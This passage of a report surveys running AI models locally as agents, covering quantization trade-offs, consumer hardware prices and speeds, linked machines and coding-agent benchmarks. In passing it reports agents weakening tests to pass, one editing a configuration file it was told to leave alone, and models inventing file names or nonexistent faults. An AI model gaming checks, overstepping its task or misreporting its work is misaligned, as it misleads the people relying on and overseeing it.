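A gentler variant trims neurons inside the less important experts. *TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model lost one point at 40 per cent expert sparsity but gained 10 per cent on code. An improvement after pruning is a reason to check how broad the tests were.

### A large model at low precision or a small one at high precision?

A fixed amount of memory can hold either a large model with few bits per weight or a smaller one with more. Kim and colleagues compared these options for Qwen3 models, counting the memory used by the cache as well as the weights. On competition maths, the 8B model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits, though both take about 9 GB. The 14B model at 8 bits also beat the 32B model at 4 bits, which takes slightly more memory. On graduate-level science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, 4 bits was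 generally the best use of memory. A 4-bit model can therefore stay close to its original and still be worse at maths than a smaller 8-bit model that takes about the same memory.

The evidence on tool use is thinner. Lian and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B-A3B at 3 bits, which takes about 12 GB, scored 47 per cent on the tool test. Qwen3-4B at 16 bits takes about 8 GB and scored 52 per cent. The larger model scored 54 per cent at 4 bits, but it then needs around 16 GB.

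Prejzner's figures allow a comparison between models of more similar file size, based on typical sizes for each format. At roughly 4.5 GB, the 11B model at 2 bits passed 4.5 per cent of the tasks, while the 7B model at 4 bits passed 50.7 per cent. With about a gigabyte more, the 11B model at 3 bits passed 71.6 per cent and the 7B model at 5 bits passed 52.2 per cent. The larger model was the better choice until its precision was cut from 3 bits to 2.

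These comparisons don't establish how far models with hundreds of billions of parameters can be compressed before they get worse. Such models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, fit on a laptop only with heavy compression, but the 2-bit agent results come from models of 7 to 11 billion parameters compressed without retraining. Larger models lost less at 3 bits in nearly every study and may also lose less at 2 bits, and *Right On Q* shows that training can recover a good deal of the loss at 2 bits. For files that people can make or download today, about 4 bits per weight is a reasonable basis for estimating what hardware an agent needs. Assuming fewer bits requires evidence from tool use with that particular model.

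## What can laptops, graphics cards and small clusters run today?

At about 4 bits per weight, an ordinary 16 GB laptop can run a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a gaming graphics card with 24 GB or more can run one of 27 billion. Larger models need a computer with a lot of unified memory, or several such computers linked together. These machines differ widely in how much memory they offer for the price and how fast the processor can read it.

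### Four classes of consumer machine

Gaming cards have the fastest memory but little of it. Nvidia's top consumer card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB that runs at up to 1,792 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*. The card launched at $1,999. By mid-November 2026, the cheapest one at Newegg, a large US retailer, cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reports that German prices started at €7,176 at the end of that month, after falling by up to 19 per cent in two weeks. The 16 GB RTX 5080 cost about $2,000 in late October, twice its launch price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*.

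Computers with unified memory offer more memory than consumer graphics cards, but at lower speed. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers, has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s. Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026) lists it at $6,995 and a new 64 GB version at $4,999. Shops were asking $7,000 to $9,000 for the 128 GB version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. A mini PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip is much cheaper, at $3,650 with 128 GB and $2,349 with 64 GB, according to Funk.

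Nvidia also sells this kind of chip for Windows laptops as the RTX Spark. Shrout notes in *Nvidia RTX Spark CPU is now official* that the top version is the same chip as the one in the DGX Spark. The first laptops shipped in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Spark devices are now officially on sale* lists prices starting at $2,599 with 24 GB of memory and ranging from $5,109 to $7,000 with 128 GB, so a 128 GB laptop can cost less than the DGX Spark desktop.

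At these prices, a gigabyte of memory costs about $206 on the RTX 5090, $55 in the DGX Spark and $29 in the AMD mini PC. But the RTX 5090 reads its memory more than six times as fast as the DGX Spark.

The speeds in the table come from Engadget, the documentation for DwarfStar (a program that runs a few large models on personal machines), and noze's company blog post *Local inference on DGX Spark*. The speeds are for different models, so they can't be used to rank the machines.

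| Class | Memory | Bandwidth | Price, October to November 2026 | Strongest model that fits | Measured writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 120 GB/s (Apple M4) | varies by model | 7B to 8B; gpt-oss-20b with almost nothing to spare | 24 tokens/s, 7B model on an M4 (Engadget) |
| Gaming card | 16 to 32 GB | up to 1,792 GB/s (RTX 5090) | about $2,000 (16 GB); from $6,599 (32 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, on 24 GB or more | 205 tokens/s, gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090 (Engadget) |
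| Unified memory | 64 to 128 GB | 273 GB/s (DGX Spark) to 546 GB/s (M4 Max) | $2,349 to $4,999 (64 GB); $3,650 to $9,000 (128 GB) | DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 2 bits, on 96 GB or more | 39 tokens/s on an M5 Max, 18 on a DGX Spark (DwarfStar) |
| Two or three linked machines | 256 to 384 GB | as above, for each machine | about $21,000 for three DGX Sparks | GLM-5.2 | 17 tokens/s on two M5 Max laptops (DwarfStar); about 21 on three DGX Sparks (noze) |

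The memory limit for a single machine is rising. AMD's Ryzen AI Max 400 chips support up to 192 GB, of which the graphics processor can use 160 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026).

Some desktop machines have far more memory, but they are office workstations. HP's ZGX Fury has 748 GB and uses Nvidia's GB300, which combines a main processor with a data-centre graphics chip. IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)* reports that Parker Johnston, who works for the IT company Insight, ran four language models and more than 30 agents on one at once, and they processed 11 million tokens in 90 minutes. A machine like this can serve a whole team and could hold some models that are too large for any consumer computer.

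### A 27B model on one gaming card

With weights at 4.5 bits, a 24 GB card has just enough memory for Qwen3.8-27B and a 100,000-token agent session. A 16 GB card can barely hold the weights, so its owner has to keep part of the model in system memory or choose a smaller model. An RTX 5090 running the same model and session has about 10 GB left over, enough for a second agent with an equally long session. It could instead hold 8-bit weights, which lose less accuracy, but these take up nearly 29 GB and leave room for only about 50,000 tokens.

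The RTX 5090's bandwidth limits this model to 117 tokens per second in a short chat and 82 in the long session. Dense models tend to reach about 70 per cent of this kind of limit on short texts. On the DGX Spark, Engadget reports 38 tokens per second for the 4.9 GB Llama 3.1 8B, where the bandwidth would allow 56. For a 70B model of about 43 GB, it reports 4.4, where the bandwidth would allow 6.3. If the RTX 5090 also reaches 70 per cent, it will generate about 80 tokens per second in a short chat. Its speed in long sessions is harder to predict. At the 34 to 49 per cent that Chen measured on longer texts, it would generate 28 to 40 tokens per second, not far below the speed of the hosted models in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions.

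The 205 tokens per second in the table is no guide to this case, since gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model.

A DGX Spark costs roughly as much as the RTX 5090 and has four times the memory, but it could generate at most 18 tokens per second with the same 27B model. Nvidia still supports running a coding agent on the Spark. Tom's Hardware reports that a new feature of Nvidia's Sync software automatically downloads Qwen3.8-27B, starts it and connects it to the coding agent OpenCode.

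### An 80B model on a 12 GB card

Qwen3-Coder-Next is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. On his blog, Lewis describes running it as a coding agent on a desktop with 128 GB of system memory and an RTX 3060, an older gaming card with 12 GB. The 4-bit file is about 48 GB, four times the card's memory.

He used llama.cpp, which can split a single layer between the graphics card and system memory. The graphics card holds the parts that every token uses, such as attention. The experts stay in system memory, where the main processor runs the few that each token uses.

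On the first attempt, the model wrote 23 tokens per second but read prompts at only 77 tokens per second. Lewis then tested other settings. Moving the experts of seven of the model's 48 expert layers onto the card raised the writing speed to 25.2 tokens per second. Processing the prompt in larger batches made a much bigger difference. With large batches and all the experts in system memory, the machine read an 8,192-token prompt at 631 tokens per second and still wrote 24.7 tokens per second. Keeping the experts off the card also left more room for the KV cache. With the cache at 8 bits, the machine could handle a context of about 131,000 tokens, and the practical maximum was around 160,000.

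The harness initially made the model very slow. Lewis connected the model to Claude Code, which starts its prompt with a header that changes with every request, so the server could not reuse its cache and took 43 seconds to reprocess about 20,600 tokens each turn. With the header switched off, a turn with 14 new tokens took 0.2 seconds. He then tried Pi, a lighter agent program whose built-in instructions take up about 1,300 tokens instead of more than 20,000, and it responded noticeably faster.

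Lewis calls the speed usable for real work, though he found the model weaker on complex tasks than its benchmark scores suggest. System memory may now be the most expensive part of such a computer. Engadget gives a price of $434 for 32 GB, and at that rate the full 128 GB would cost about $1,700.

### A 284B model on a laptop

DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek released the model's expert weights in a 4-bit format, and a file that keeps that format is about 156 GB, too large for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) built DwarfStar to run the model with a mix of roughly 2-bit and 8-bit weights that fits in 96 or 128 GB.

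According to the program's documentation, only the routed experts, the ones the router chooses between, get the low precision. Each expert has three matrices, two in a format of about 2 bits and the third in a slightly larger one. The router, the attention layers and the shared experts, which every token passes through, keep a higher precision. This makes sense because an error in one routed expert affects only the tokens sent to it, while an error in the attention layers affects every token. The routed experts also make up most of the model, so compressing them saves nearly as much space as compressing everything. andreaborio's *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF* distributes a version that takes up about 87 GB, an average of 2.4 bits per parameter.

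DwarfStar's developer claims in the documentation that these files work well with coding agents and call tools reliably. But 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a page that offers copies of the same files, warns that their quality is lower than the full-precision version's.

The model's cache is also small. In *Add M5 Max 40 GPU (128 GB) benchmark data and visualization* (Chida82, 2026), a contribution to the project, the cache for a context of about 65,700 tokens took up only 1.4 GB. Qwen3.8-27B would need 4.3 GB for the same text, though it has less than a tenth as many parameters.

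DwarfStar's own tests compare the speed, in tokens per second, of an Apple M5 Max laptop and a DGX Spark, each with 128 GB of memory.

| Text already processed | M5 Max, reading | M5 Max, writing | DGX Spark, reading | DGX Spark, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 790 | 39 | 826 | 18 |
| 16,384 tokens | 573 | 36 | 872 | 15 |
| 32,768 tokens | 557 | 34 | 856 | 14 |
| 65,536 tokens | 399 | 28 | 823 | 14 |

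The laptop generates text about twice as fast as the DGX Spark, but the DGX Spark processes input about twice as fast at the longest context. Generation speed usually matters more for an agent as long as the cache is intact. At the longest context, the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data would take 10 seconds on the laptop and 17 on the DGX Spark. If the cache were lost, the DGX Spark could reprocess all 65,536 tokens in about 80 seconds, compared with two minutes on the laptop.

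Other software may be faster. The local ai registry, a collection of benchmark results on Hugging Face, lists a peak of 47 tokens per second for a 3-bit version on one DGX Spark. A peak is a poor guide to speed over a long session, but the gap suggests that the machine can run faster than the table shows.

Computers with less memory can keep some of the experts on disk. DwarfStar's documentation suggests holding about 32 GB of experts in a 64 GB MacBook's memory and loading the rest as needed. More recent models also depend on the disk. According to the newer documentation in DwarfStar's *ds4*, a 2-bit version of Qwen3.8 Flash Next suits a 64 GB Mac because it loads only 45 GB of weights into memory and leaves another 102 GB of lookup tables on the drive. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash no longer fits in the memory of one 128 GB machine even at 2 bits, so users have to stream part of it from disk or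 add a second machine.

### Linking machines together

Software can divide a model between machines in two ways. The simpler one, pipeline parallelism, gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. With two machines, the first runs its layers for each token, sends the intermediate result to the second and waits while the second runs the rest. Their combined memory can hold a larger model, but a single user's text comes no faster because the machines take turns. Sending the intermediate results over the connection makes it a little slower. When DwarfStar ran a 91 GB version of V4 Flash on M5 Max laptops, the speed fell from 30.6 tokens per second on one machine to 24.7 on two.

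Adding a second machine does speed up reading a prompt, because the software can cut the prompt into chunks and the first machine can start on the next chunk while the second is still working on the previous one. The two laptops were 1.85 times as fast as one at reading a prompt of about 64,000 tokens, even though the pair ran the 4-bit model and the single laptop ran the smaller 2-bit one.

Splitting a model by layer sends little data, so it works over almost any connection, but network delays slow it down. These are the speeds for the same two laptops and an 8,192-token prompt.

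| Connection | Round-trip delay | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbolt 5 cable | 0.45 ms | 583 tokens/s | 25.1 tokens/s |
| Wi-Fi | 77 ms | 251 tokens/s | 10.7 tokens/s |
| Internet | 152 ms | 115 tokens/s | 3.6 tokens/s |

People in different places could therefore pool their computers over the internet to run a model that none of them could run alone. The documentation recommends this only for trying a model out. Writing the 214 tokens of a typical agent step would take a minute.

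Tensor parallelism, the other method, splits every layer between the machines. Both work on the same token at the same time, and each reads only its own half of the experts, which can shorten the time per token. But they must exchange partial results before starting the next layer. V4 Flash has 43 layers, so even one exchange per layer, each taking half the round-trip delay, would add 10 milliseconds per token over the cable and 1.7 seconds over the Wi-Fi in the table. DwarfStar therefore uses a Thunderbolt 5 cable, preferably with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer write directly into the other's memory and avoids most of the delay of ordinary networking.

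With this set-up, two 128 GB laptops ran GLM-5.2, a model whose 2-bit file is about 202 GB. Each laptop held half of the routed experts and a full copy of everything else. Together they processed prompts at 94 tokens per second and generated text at 16.8. One laptop streaming the model from its drive generated 4.8 tokens per second. Most of that difference probably comes from using memory instead of the drive, so the comparison does not isolate the speedup from splitting the model. The tests used short contexts of up to about 4,000 tokens. In the August 2026 version of DwarfStar, this mode worked from the command line but not yet with the program's server or coding agent.

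The three linked DGX Sparks that noze describes ran the same model with much more context. One configuration could hold 348,000 tokens. It generated about 21 tokens per second on structured output, such as code or data in a fixed format, and 13.6 to 19 on mixed work. Another configuration reached 25 or 26 tokens per second but could hold only 235,000 tokens. noze warns that buyers who see the longest context and the highest speed listed together might expect to get both at once.

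An owner of several machines may not need to link them. Alex Lisle, the chief technology officer of the security company Reality Defender, has four DGX Sparks at his desk, each running a different model. IT Brew reports that some of the models write code and another checks it for flaws, a loop that could take eight or nine rounds and had become expensive with hosted models. The machines only have to pass finished text to each other, so an ordinary network is fast enough. Sanfilippo suggests something in between, in which two machines run different models and combine their predictions for the next token.

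### Models too large for home

Kimi K2.6 needs about 600 GB at 4 bits. Five 128 GB machines have 640 GB in total, which would leave 8 GB on each for the cache, the operating system and other software, so six is more realistic. Six of the AMD mini PCs would cost about $22,000, and six DGX Sparks about $42,000. Compressed to the 2.4 bits per parameter of the V4 Flash file, K2.6 would take up about 305 GB and could fit on three machines, though it might not work well enough at that precision. HP's 748 GB workstation could hold the 4-bit version by itself.

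Kimi K3 is much further out of reach. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, which is already only 4 bits each, so the usual 4-bit compression would save nothing. Eleven 128 GB machines could hold the weights but almost nothing else. At 2.4 bits per parameter, the model would still need about 850 GB, more memory than the HP workstation has. K3 was also one of the strongest models of any kind when it came out. Engadget reports that in July 2026 only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

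Apple's Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory came closest to making models of this size practical at home. Two of them ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4 Flash, at 4 bits and generated 11.5 tokens per second in a short DwarfStar test. Two would also have enough memory for K3 at 2.4 bits. But according to siliconlab's *What to Buy for Local Inference?*, Apple has stopped selling the 512 GB version, which cost about €10,000 to €12,000.

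A user willing to wait could still run a very large model by streaming it from a solid-state drive. In DwarfStar's test of GLM-5.2 on one laptop, streaming cut the reading speed to 3 to 5 tokens per second, so the 875 new tokens of a typical agent step would take three to five minutes to read before the model wrote anything. K3's weights are about seven times the size of that GLM-5.2 file, and a laptop would have to fetch a larger share of them from the drive.

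## How well do locally run models work as agents?

The best local models now work well as agents on short coding tasks with a clear test of success, but they still get stuck on long, open-ended tasks. An agent has to produce tool calls that the harness can execute, recover when a call fails, and keep to its goal over dozens of steps, so a 27B model that runs at a usable speed may still fail to finish a job by itself. Some popular benchmarks make local models look closer to the best cloud models than they are.

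### Small error rates add up

Suppose that every step of a task must succeed and that errors are independent, so that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely. Then:

*chance of finishing = (success rate per step)^(number of steps)*

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% |

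Raising a model's success rate per step from 97 to 99 per cent nearly triples its chance of finishing a 50-step task, though a user might not notice the difference in a chat.

Real agents often do better than this because they can fix many of their errors. If an agent gets 3 per cent of its steps wrong but fixes two thirds of those errors, its effective error rate is 1 per cent. In kuroko's *Benchmarking Local Coding LLMs*, two models had to correct a misspelled word in three files with a tool that replaces text only if the model quotes the old text exactly. Over three runs, 12 of Qwen3.5-9B's 21 edits failed because the spacing didn't match, but it finished every run by adjusting the quoted text. Devstral, a 24B coding model from the French company Mistral, failed 13 of 21 edits and retried almost the same text until the harness stopped it.

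Errors also cluster in particular tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated attempts show how far a model's failures come from unreliability. AI Productivity's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters* reports that this 80B model, which Lewis ran with a 12 GB card, solved 40.0 per cent of coding tasks on a single attempt and 64.6 per cent within five. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 92 per cent within five. Claude Opus 4.6, a cloud model, solved 51.7 per cent on one attempt but only 58.3 per cent within five. The local model could therefore solve about as many of the tasks, but less consistently.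 (The percentages fit a set of 48 tasks, so its lead within five attempts may be only three tasks.)

Valid tool calls are now the easiest requirement to meet, because software can enforce the format. llama.cpp can turn a required format into a grammar and block any token that would break it. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) used this feature with three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook, and all 60 replies had the correct structure. In a separate 14-question test of choosing tools and filling in their calls, every model got at least 13 right, including five questions that needed no tool. The 12B model's one miss was a valid call that looked up a software project under the wrong owner's name. A real service would have returned an error or somebody else's project.

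### Coding and terminal scores

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works in a command line on jobs such as installing software or repairing a broken system, and a script checks the result.

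| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.7% | – | – |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 68% | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0% | 42.9% | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73.4% | 51.5% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.8% | – | 73.0% |
| Inkling 2 Mini (26B) | 79.2% | – | 71.6% |
| Cloud: Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 78.2% |
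| Cloud: Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | – | – |
| Cloud: GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | – | – |
| Cloud: Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | – | – |

Developers reported most of the local models' scores themselves. Qwen's figures, which include the scores for Gemma and Opus 4.6, come from Alibaba Cloud, Qwen and a summary titled *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*. Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts model from the US company Thinking Machines. Its scores and the 77.8 for Qwen3.8-27B come from the company's launch table, reproduced in Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). The scores for gpt-oss-20b and Devstral come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)*, which collects published results. Ellis quotes the score for Opus 4.8 in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the two highest scores.

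In Ellis's June 2026 comparison, Qwen3.6-27B failed 23 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and Opus 4.8 failed 11 per cent. By September, Opus 5 failed 3 per cent, while the new Qwen3.8-27B still failed 22 per cent. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4 per cent on Vals AI's list, so the gap depends more on whether a model fits on a home machine than on whether it is open.

Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 per cent on DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark, up from 13.3 per cent for the 3.6 version. The newer model gained less than one point on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the older test no longer measures much of the progress in models of this size.

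Parameter count is a poor guide to performance. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 18.7 per cent on version 2.0 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B at 41.6 per cent. The dense Qwen3.6-27B also beat the slightly larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on both tests, though the larger model runs much faster on the same machine.

Few home machines could reproduce the conditions of Qwen's coding tests. Qwen tested Qwen3.8-27B with a context window of 256K tokens. Running the model that way with uncompressed weights takes about 71 GB of memory, so a user with a 24 GB card has to compress the weights and use a shorter context, which may lower the score.

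### Using a browser or a desktop

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and returns mouse clicks and keystrokes, so it can operate programs that have no interface for other software. Qwen3.8-27B can process images, and its developer reports large gains over the previous version.

| Benchmark, all figures Qwen's own | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
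| WebArena-Verified (browser) | 48.8 | 64.8 | – |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 70.3 | 81.9 | 62.0 |

The table suggests that someone with a gaming card can now run a desktop agent that would have been among the best available early in the year. It doesn't show how the local model compares with the best cloud models available at its release, because Opus 4.6 was about six months old when Qwen3.8 came out.

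Much smaller models can also operate a browser. Microsoft's Fara-7B takes screenshots of web pages as input and outputs actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. Like other 7B models, it fits on an ordinary laptop when compressed.

Small models can misread the screen, though. Lasn gave the smallest Gemma 4 model, E4B, screenshots of code and asked for 13 facts. It got 5 right by default and 8 when it wrote out its reasoning first. All three Gemma 4 sizes did better on a chart and a table, getting 12 to 17 of 17 facts right. An agent that misreads a button or a price may carry the mistake into every later step.

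### Problems with the coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified draws on public code, so a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Its 500 problems come from the full SWE-bench set, which covers only 12 open-source projects. One of them, the web framework Django, supplies 850 of the full set's 2,294 problems (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

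Some of the tests are also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that scores 97 per cent fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. It could pass them by luck, because a flawed test rejects only some correct solutions, or because it has learned the original fix. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

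Testers don't all use the same problems either. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its systems, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Even on the full set, chance moves a score near 78 per cent by about two points in either direction, so Inkling's 1.4-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B is little evidence that it is the better model.

SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer tasks from a wider range of projects, designed to be harder to memorise. Qwen says it corrected problematic tasks in the benchmark before testing its own models, but it copied the official score for Opus 4.6, so the scores it reports for Qwen3.8-27B (61.7 per cent) and Opus (53.4 per cent) come from different versions of the test. Thinking Machines reports 73.8 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B on a third version, v2 Hard.

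The harness can change a score as much as the model does. One user claims in *90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8* to have raised Qwen3.6-27B from 77.2 to 90.0 per cent without changing its weights. The user had an elaborate agent system and twelve RTX 4090 cards, each modified to hold 48 GB. Nobody appears to have confirmed the result. Alibaba's AgentScope project compared nine models on 150 tasks in three harnesses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between 56.7 and 68.3 depending on the harness, while Opus 4.6 varied by only 2.3 points. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 72.1 and Opus 77.6, a much narrower gap than many users report.

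Developers can also tune a model or its settings to do well on tests. In *Bench maxed*, a discussion of Qwen3.8-27B on Hugging Face, one user complains that the default setting makes the model reason for a very long time, which raises its scores but uses time and tokens that the results table leaves out. Another replies that the model is simply better and that most benchmarks require real generalisation. Epoch AI considers small open models more likely than others to be optimised for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* gives some support for this, finding that across 17 benchmarks, open models of all sizes trailed closed ones by nearly twice as much when the test data were private. It also warns that faulty hosting of the open models may have widened the gap on the private tests.

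Cloud models can also score badly for reasons other than ability. Inkling 2 Mini reportedly tied with Claude Opus 5.5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, but Botmonster Tech points out that cloud models refuse many of the tasks and get zero for them.

### Short tasks on home machines

kuroko tested four local models on one RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card with 16 GB. The eleven coding tasks included renaming a function in three files, fixing a security hole and adding a feature to a small program. Scripts checked the results and caught several ways of cheating, such as weakening the tests. The whole project took 232 runs, and the table gives the final set for each model.

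| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed every time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at about 3 bits | 29 of 29 | 11 of 11 | 82 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27 of 33 | 9 of 11 | 24 seconds |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 of 33 | 6 of 11 | 32 seconds |
| Devstral 24B | 13 of 33 | 4 of 11 | 70 seconds |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would still pass 29 runs in a row about once in 21 tries. During testing, kuroko also repaired the harness and adjusted one task. The harness had been applying edits meant for three files to a single file, and the checking script had been finding the misspelled word in the harness's own logs. All the tasks fitted in a context of 8,192 tokens, far less than a typical session in Zhu and colleagues' data uses.

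Gemma and Devstral sometimes read the relevant files and then stopped without editing anything. Inkling 2 Mini may have a similar weakness. It has high benchmark scores, but in the first independent test of real coding work that Botmonster Tech found, it read the code without changing any files and so ranked below Qwen3.8-27B.

Raschka, in *Using Local Coding Agents*, tested the effect of the harness more directly. He first gave several models five problems and asked only for the next tool call. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose correctly on three, the similar-sized North Mini Code on one, and the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B on none. He then gave the models five tasks to complete in full agent harnesses. Qwen and North Mini Code each solved four in Qwen Code and all five in Claude Code. A harness lets a model see the result of a poor choice and try something else, so a single-step test can understate what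 the model will finish.

Raschka's agent test has five tasks, too few to rank models of similar strength. Nemotron 3 Nano did about as well as the others in that test, but Wizwand's *Agentic on Terminal Bench 2.0* lists it at 8.5 per cent and the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 40.5 per cent. Raschka also notes that his tests measured whether the code worked, not whether it was readable or well designed. He says models of this size are good enough for many tasks, but he still does most of his own work with cloud models.

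Whether reasoning helps depends on the model and the task. When Lasn asked Gemma 4 26B to write ten JavaScript functions, it got all ten right in 51 seconds without a reasoning step, but only five right in 14 minutes with reasoning. On a short agent test, however, reasoning raised the smallest model's score from 3 to 5 out of 6.

### Long tasks

Ellis runs a small software company and wanted a local model to replace some of its cloud use. After trouble with compressed models on older gaming cards, he bought a professional card with 96 GB of memory for about $12,000. He ran Qwen3.6-27B on it with 8-bit weights, an uncompressed cache and the full context window, so severe compression cannot explain the problems he had with this setup.

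When Ellis asked which commands to add to one of the company's programs, the model made some reasonable suggestions and then repeated them for half an hour. He had already switched on the setting that Qwen recommends to prevent endless repetition, which penalises repeated words. He also asked the model to add a new output format to a whole set of commands. It finished the first one or two, with tests, but then got stuck on an unwanted warning message. When Ellis suggested a workaround, the model damaged the file it was writing and could not repair it. A colleague saw similar failures. Ellis concludes that nobody should leave this model alone with a long task.

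His account comes from one company with unusually demanding software. Most of its code is in Go and coordinates many processes at once, whereas SWE-bench tests only Python. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, was much more impressed with the same model and called it the first local model that made sense to him as a general intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can be excellent for conversation and small programs and still fail after an hour of unattended work.

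A better measure of this would be METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's log of updates runs to May 2026, and its last open-weight entry is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, with a horizon of 58 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set of tasks. Kimi is too large for most home machines, but gpt-oss-120b fits in 128 GB of memory and had a horizon of about 45 minutes. Qwen3.6-27B scores three times as high as gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, so its horizon is probably longer, but a benchmark score can't be converted into hours.

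Cloud models also fail many long tasks. InternLM's *WildClawBench* has 60 tasks, which typically take about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls each. According to Clauday's *WildClawBench Says Claude Opus 4.7 Tops Out at 62.2%*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2 per cent in an early round, and none of the other 18 models reached 60 per cent.

### Which jobs a local agent can finish

Local agents can finish short jobs unaided when the instructions are specific and a test can confirm the result. All four of kuroko's models could fix a small bug, list a program's web addresses, close a security hole and write tests. Qwen3.5-9B, which fits on a laptop, could also rename functions and correct text across several files. Good instructions let local agents handle more kinds of work. After Ellis wrote detailed guidance for one of his open-source projects, a local model added new tools to the project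 faster than human contributors did and tested its own work.

Jobs that involve new structure or judgement need supervision. The 9B model failed every attempt to merge four similar functions into one or to add a new option to a program. Ellis's most valuable result came from data analysis, when a local model helped him discover that a customer had under-reported its licences for over a year. But earlier versions had read 27.3K as 273,000, and one ignored how heavily a customer used the product and so wrongly predicted that the customer would leave. He caught these errors by checking the work. Even a correct solution can have side effects. In kuroko's test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made the right edits but then installed extra software to check them, which changed a configuration file it was supposed to leave alone. One commenter on *How far behind are open models* likes a 27B model partly because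 it "forces tight supervision", which helps him keep understanding his own code.

Locally run models often fail at open-ended jobs. Ellis asked a Qwen model on an older card for a forensic report on a computer "from every angle". The model read file after file until its context was full, then invented file names. It wrote a clear report when he asked for a quick look at who used the machine and why. Automated code review also failed at his company, because the model reported concurrency faults that did not exist. Qwen3.8-27B may do better, but Qwen reports that it solves only 20.4 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of very hard agent problems, on the first attempt, compared with 10.6 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B.

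An owner can make up for some of this unreliability by repeating a job. A home machine can try it five times overnight for the price of electricity, and a script can keep whichever attempt passes the tests. Retrying this way could raise the share of tasks Qwen3-Coder-Next solves from 40 per cent to nearly 65. It only works if the tests reject wrong answers and a failed attempt does no lasting harm, which is true of code in an isolated folder but not of sending emails or spending money.

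## Can the same machines fine-tune these models?

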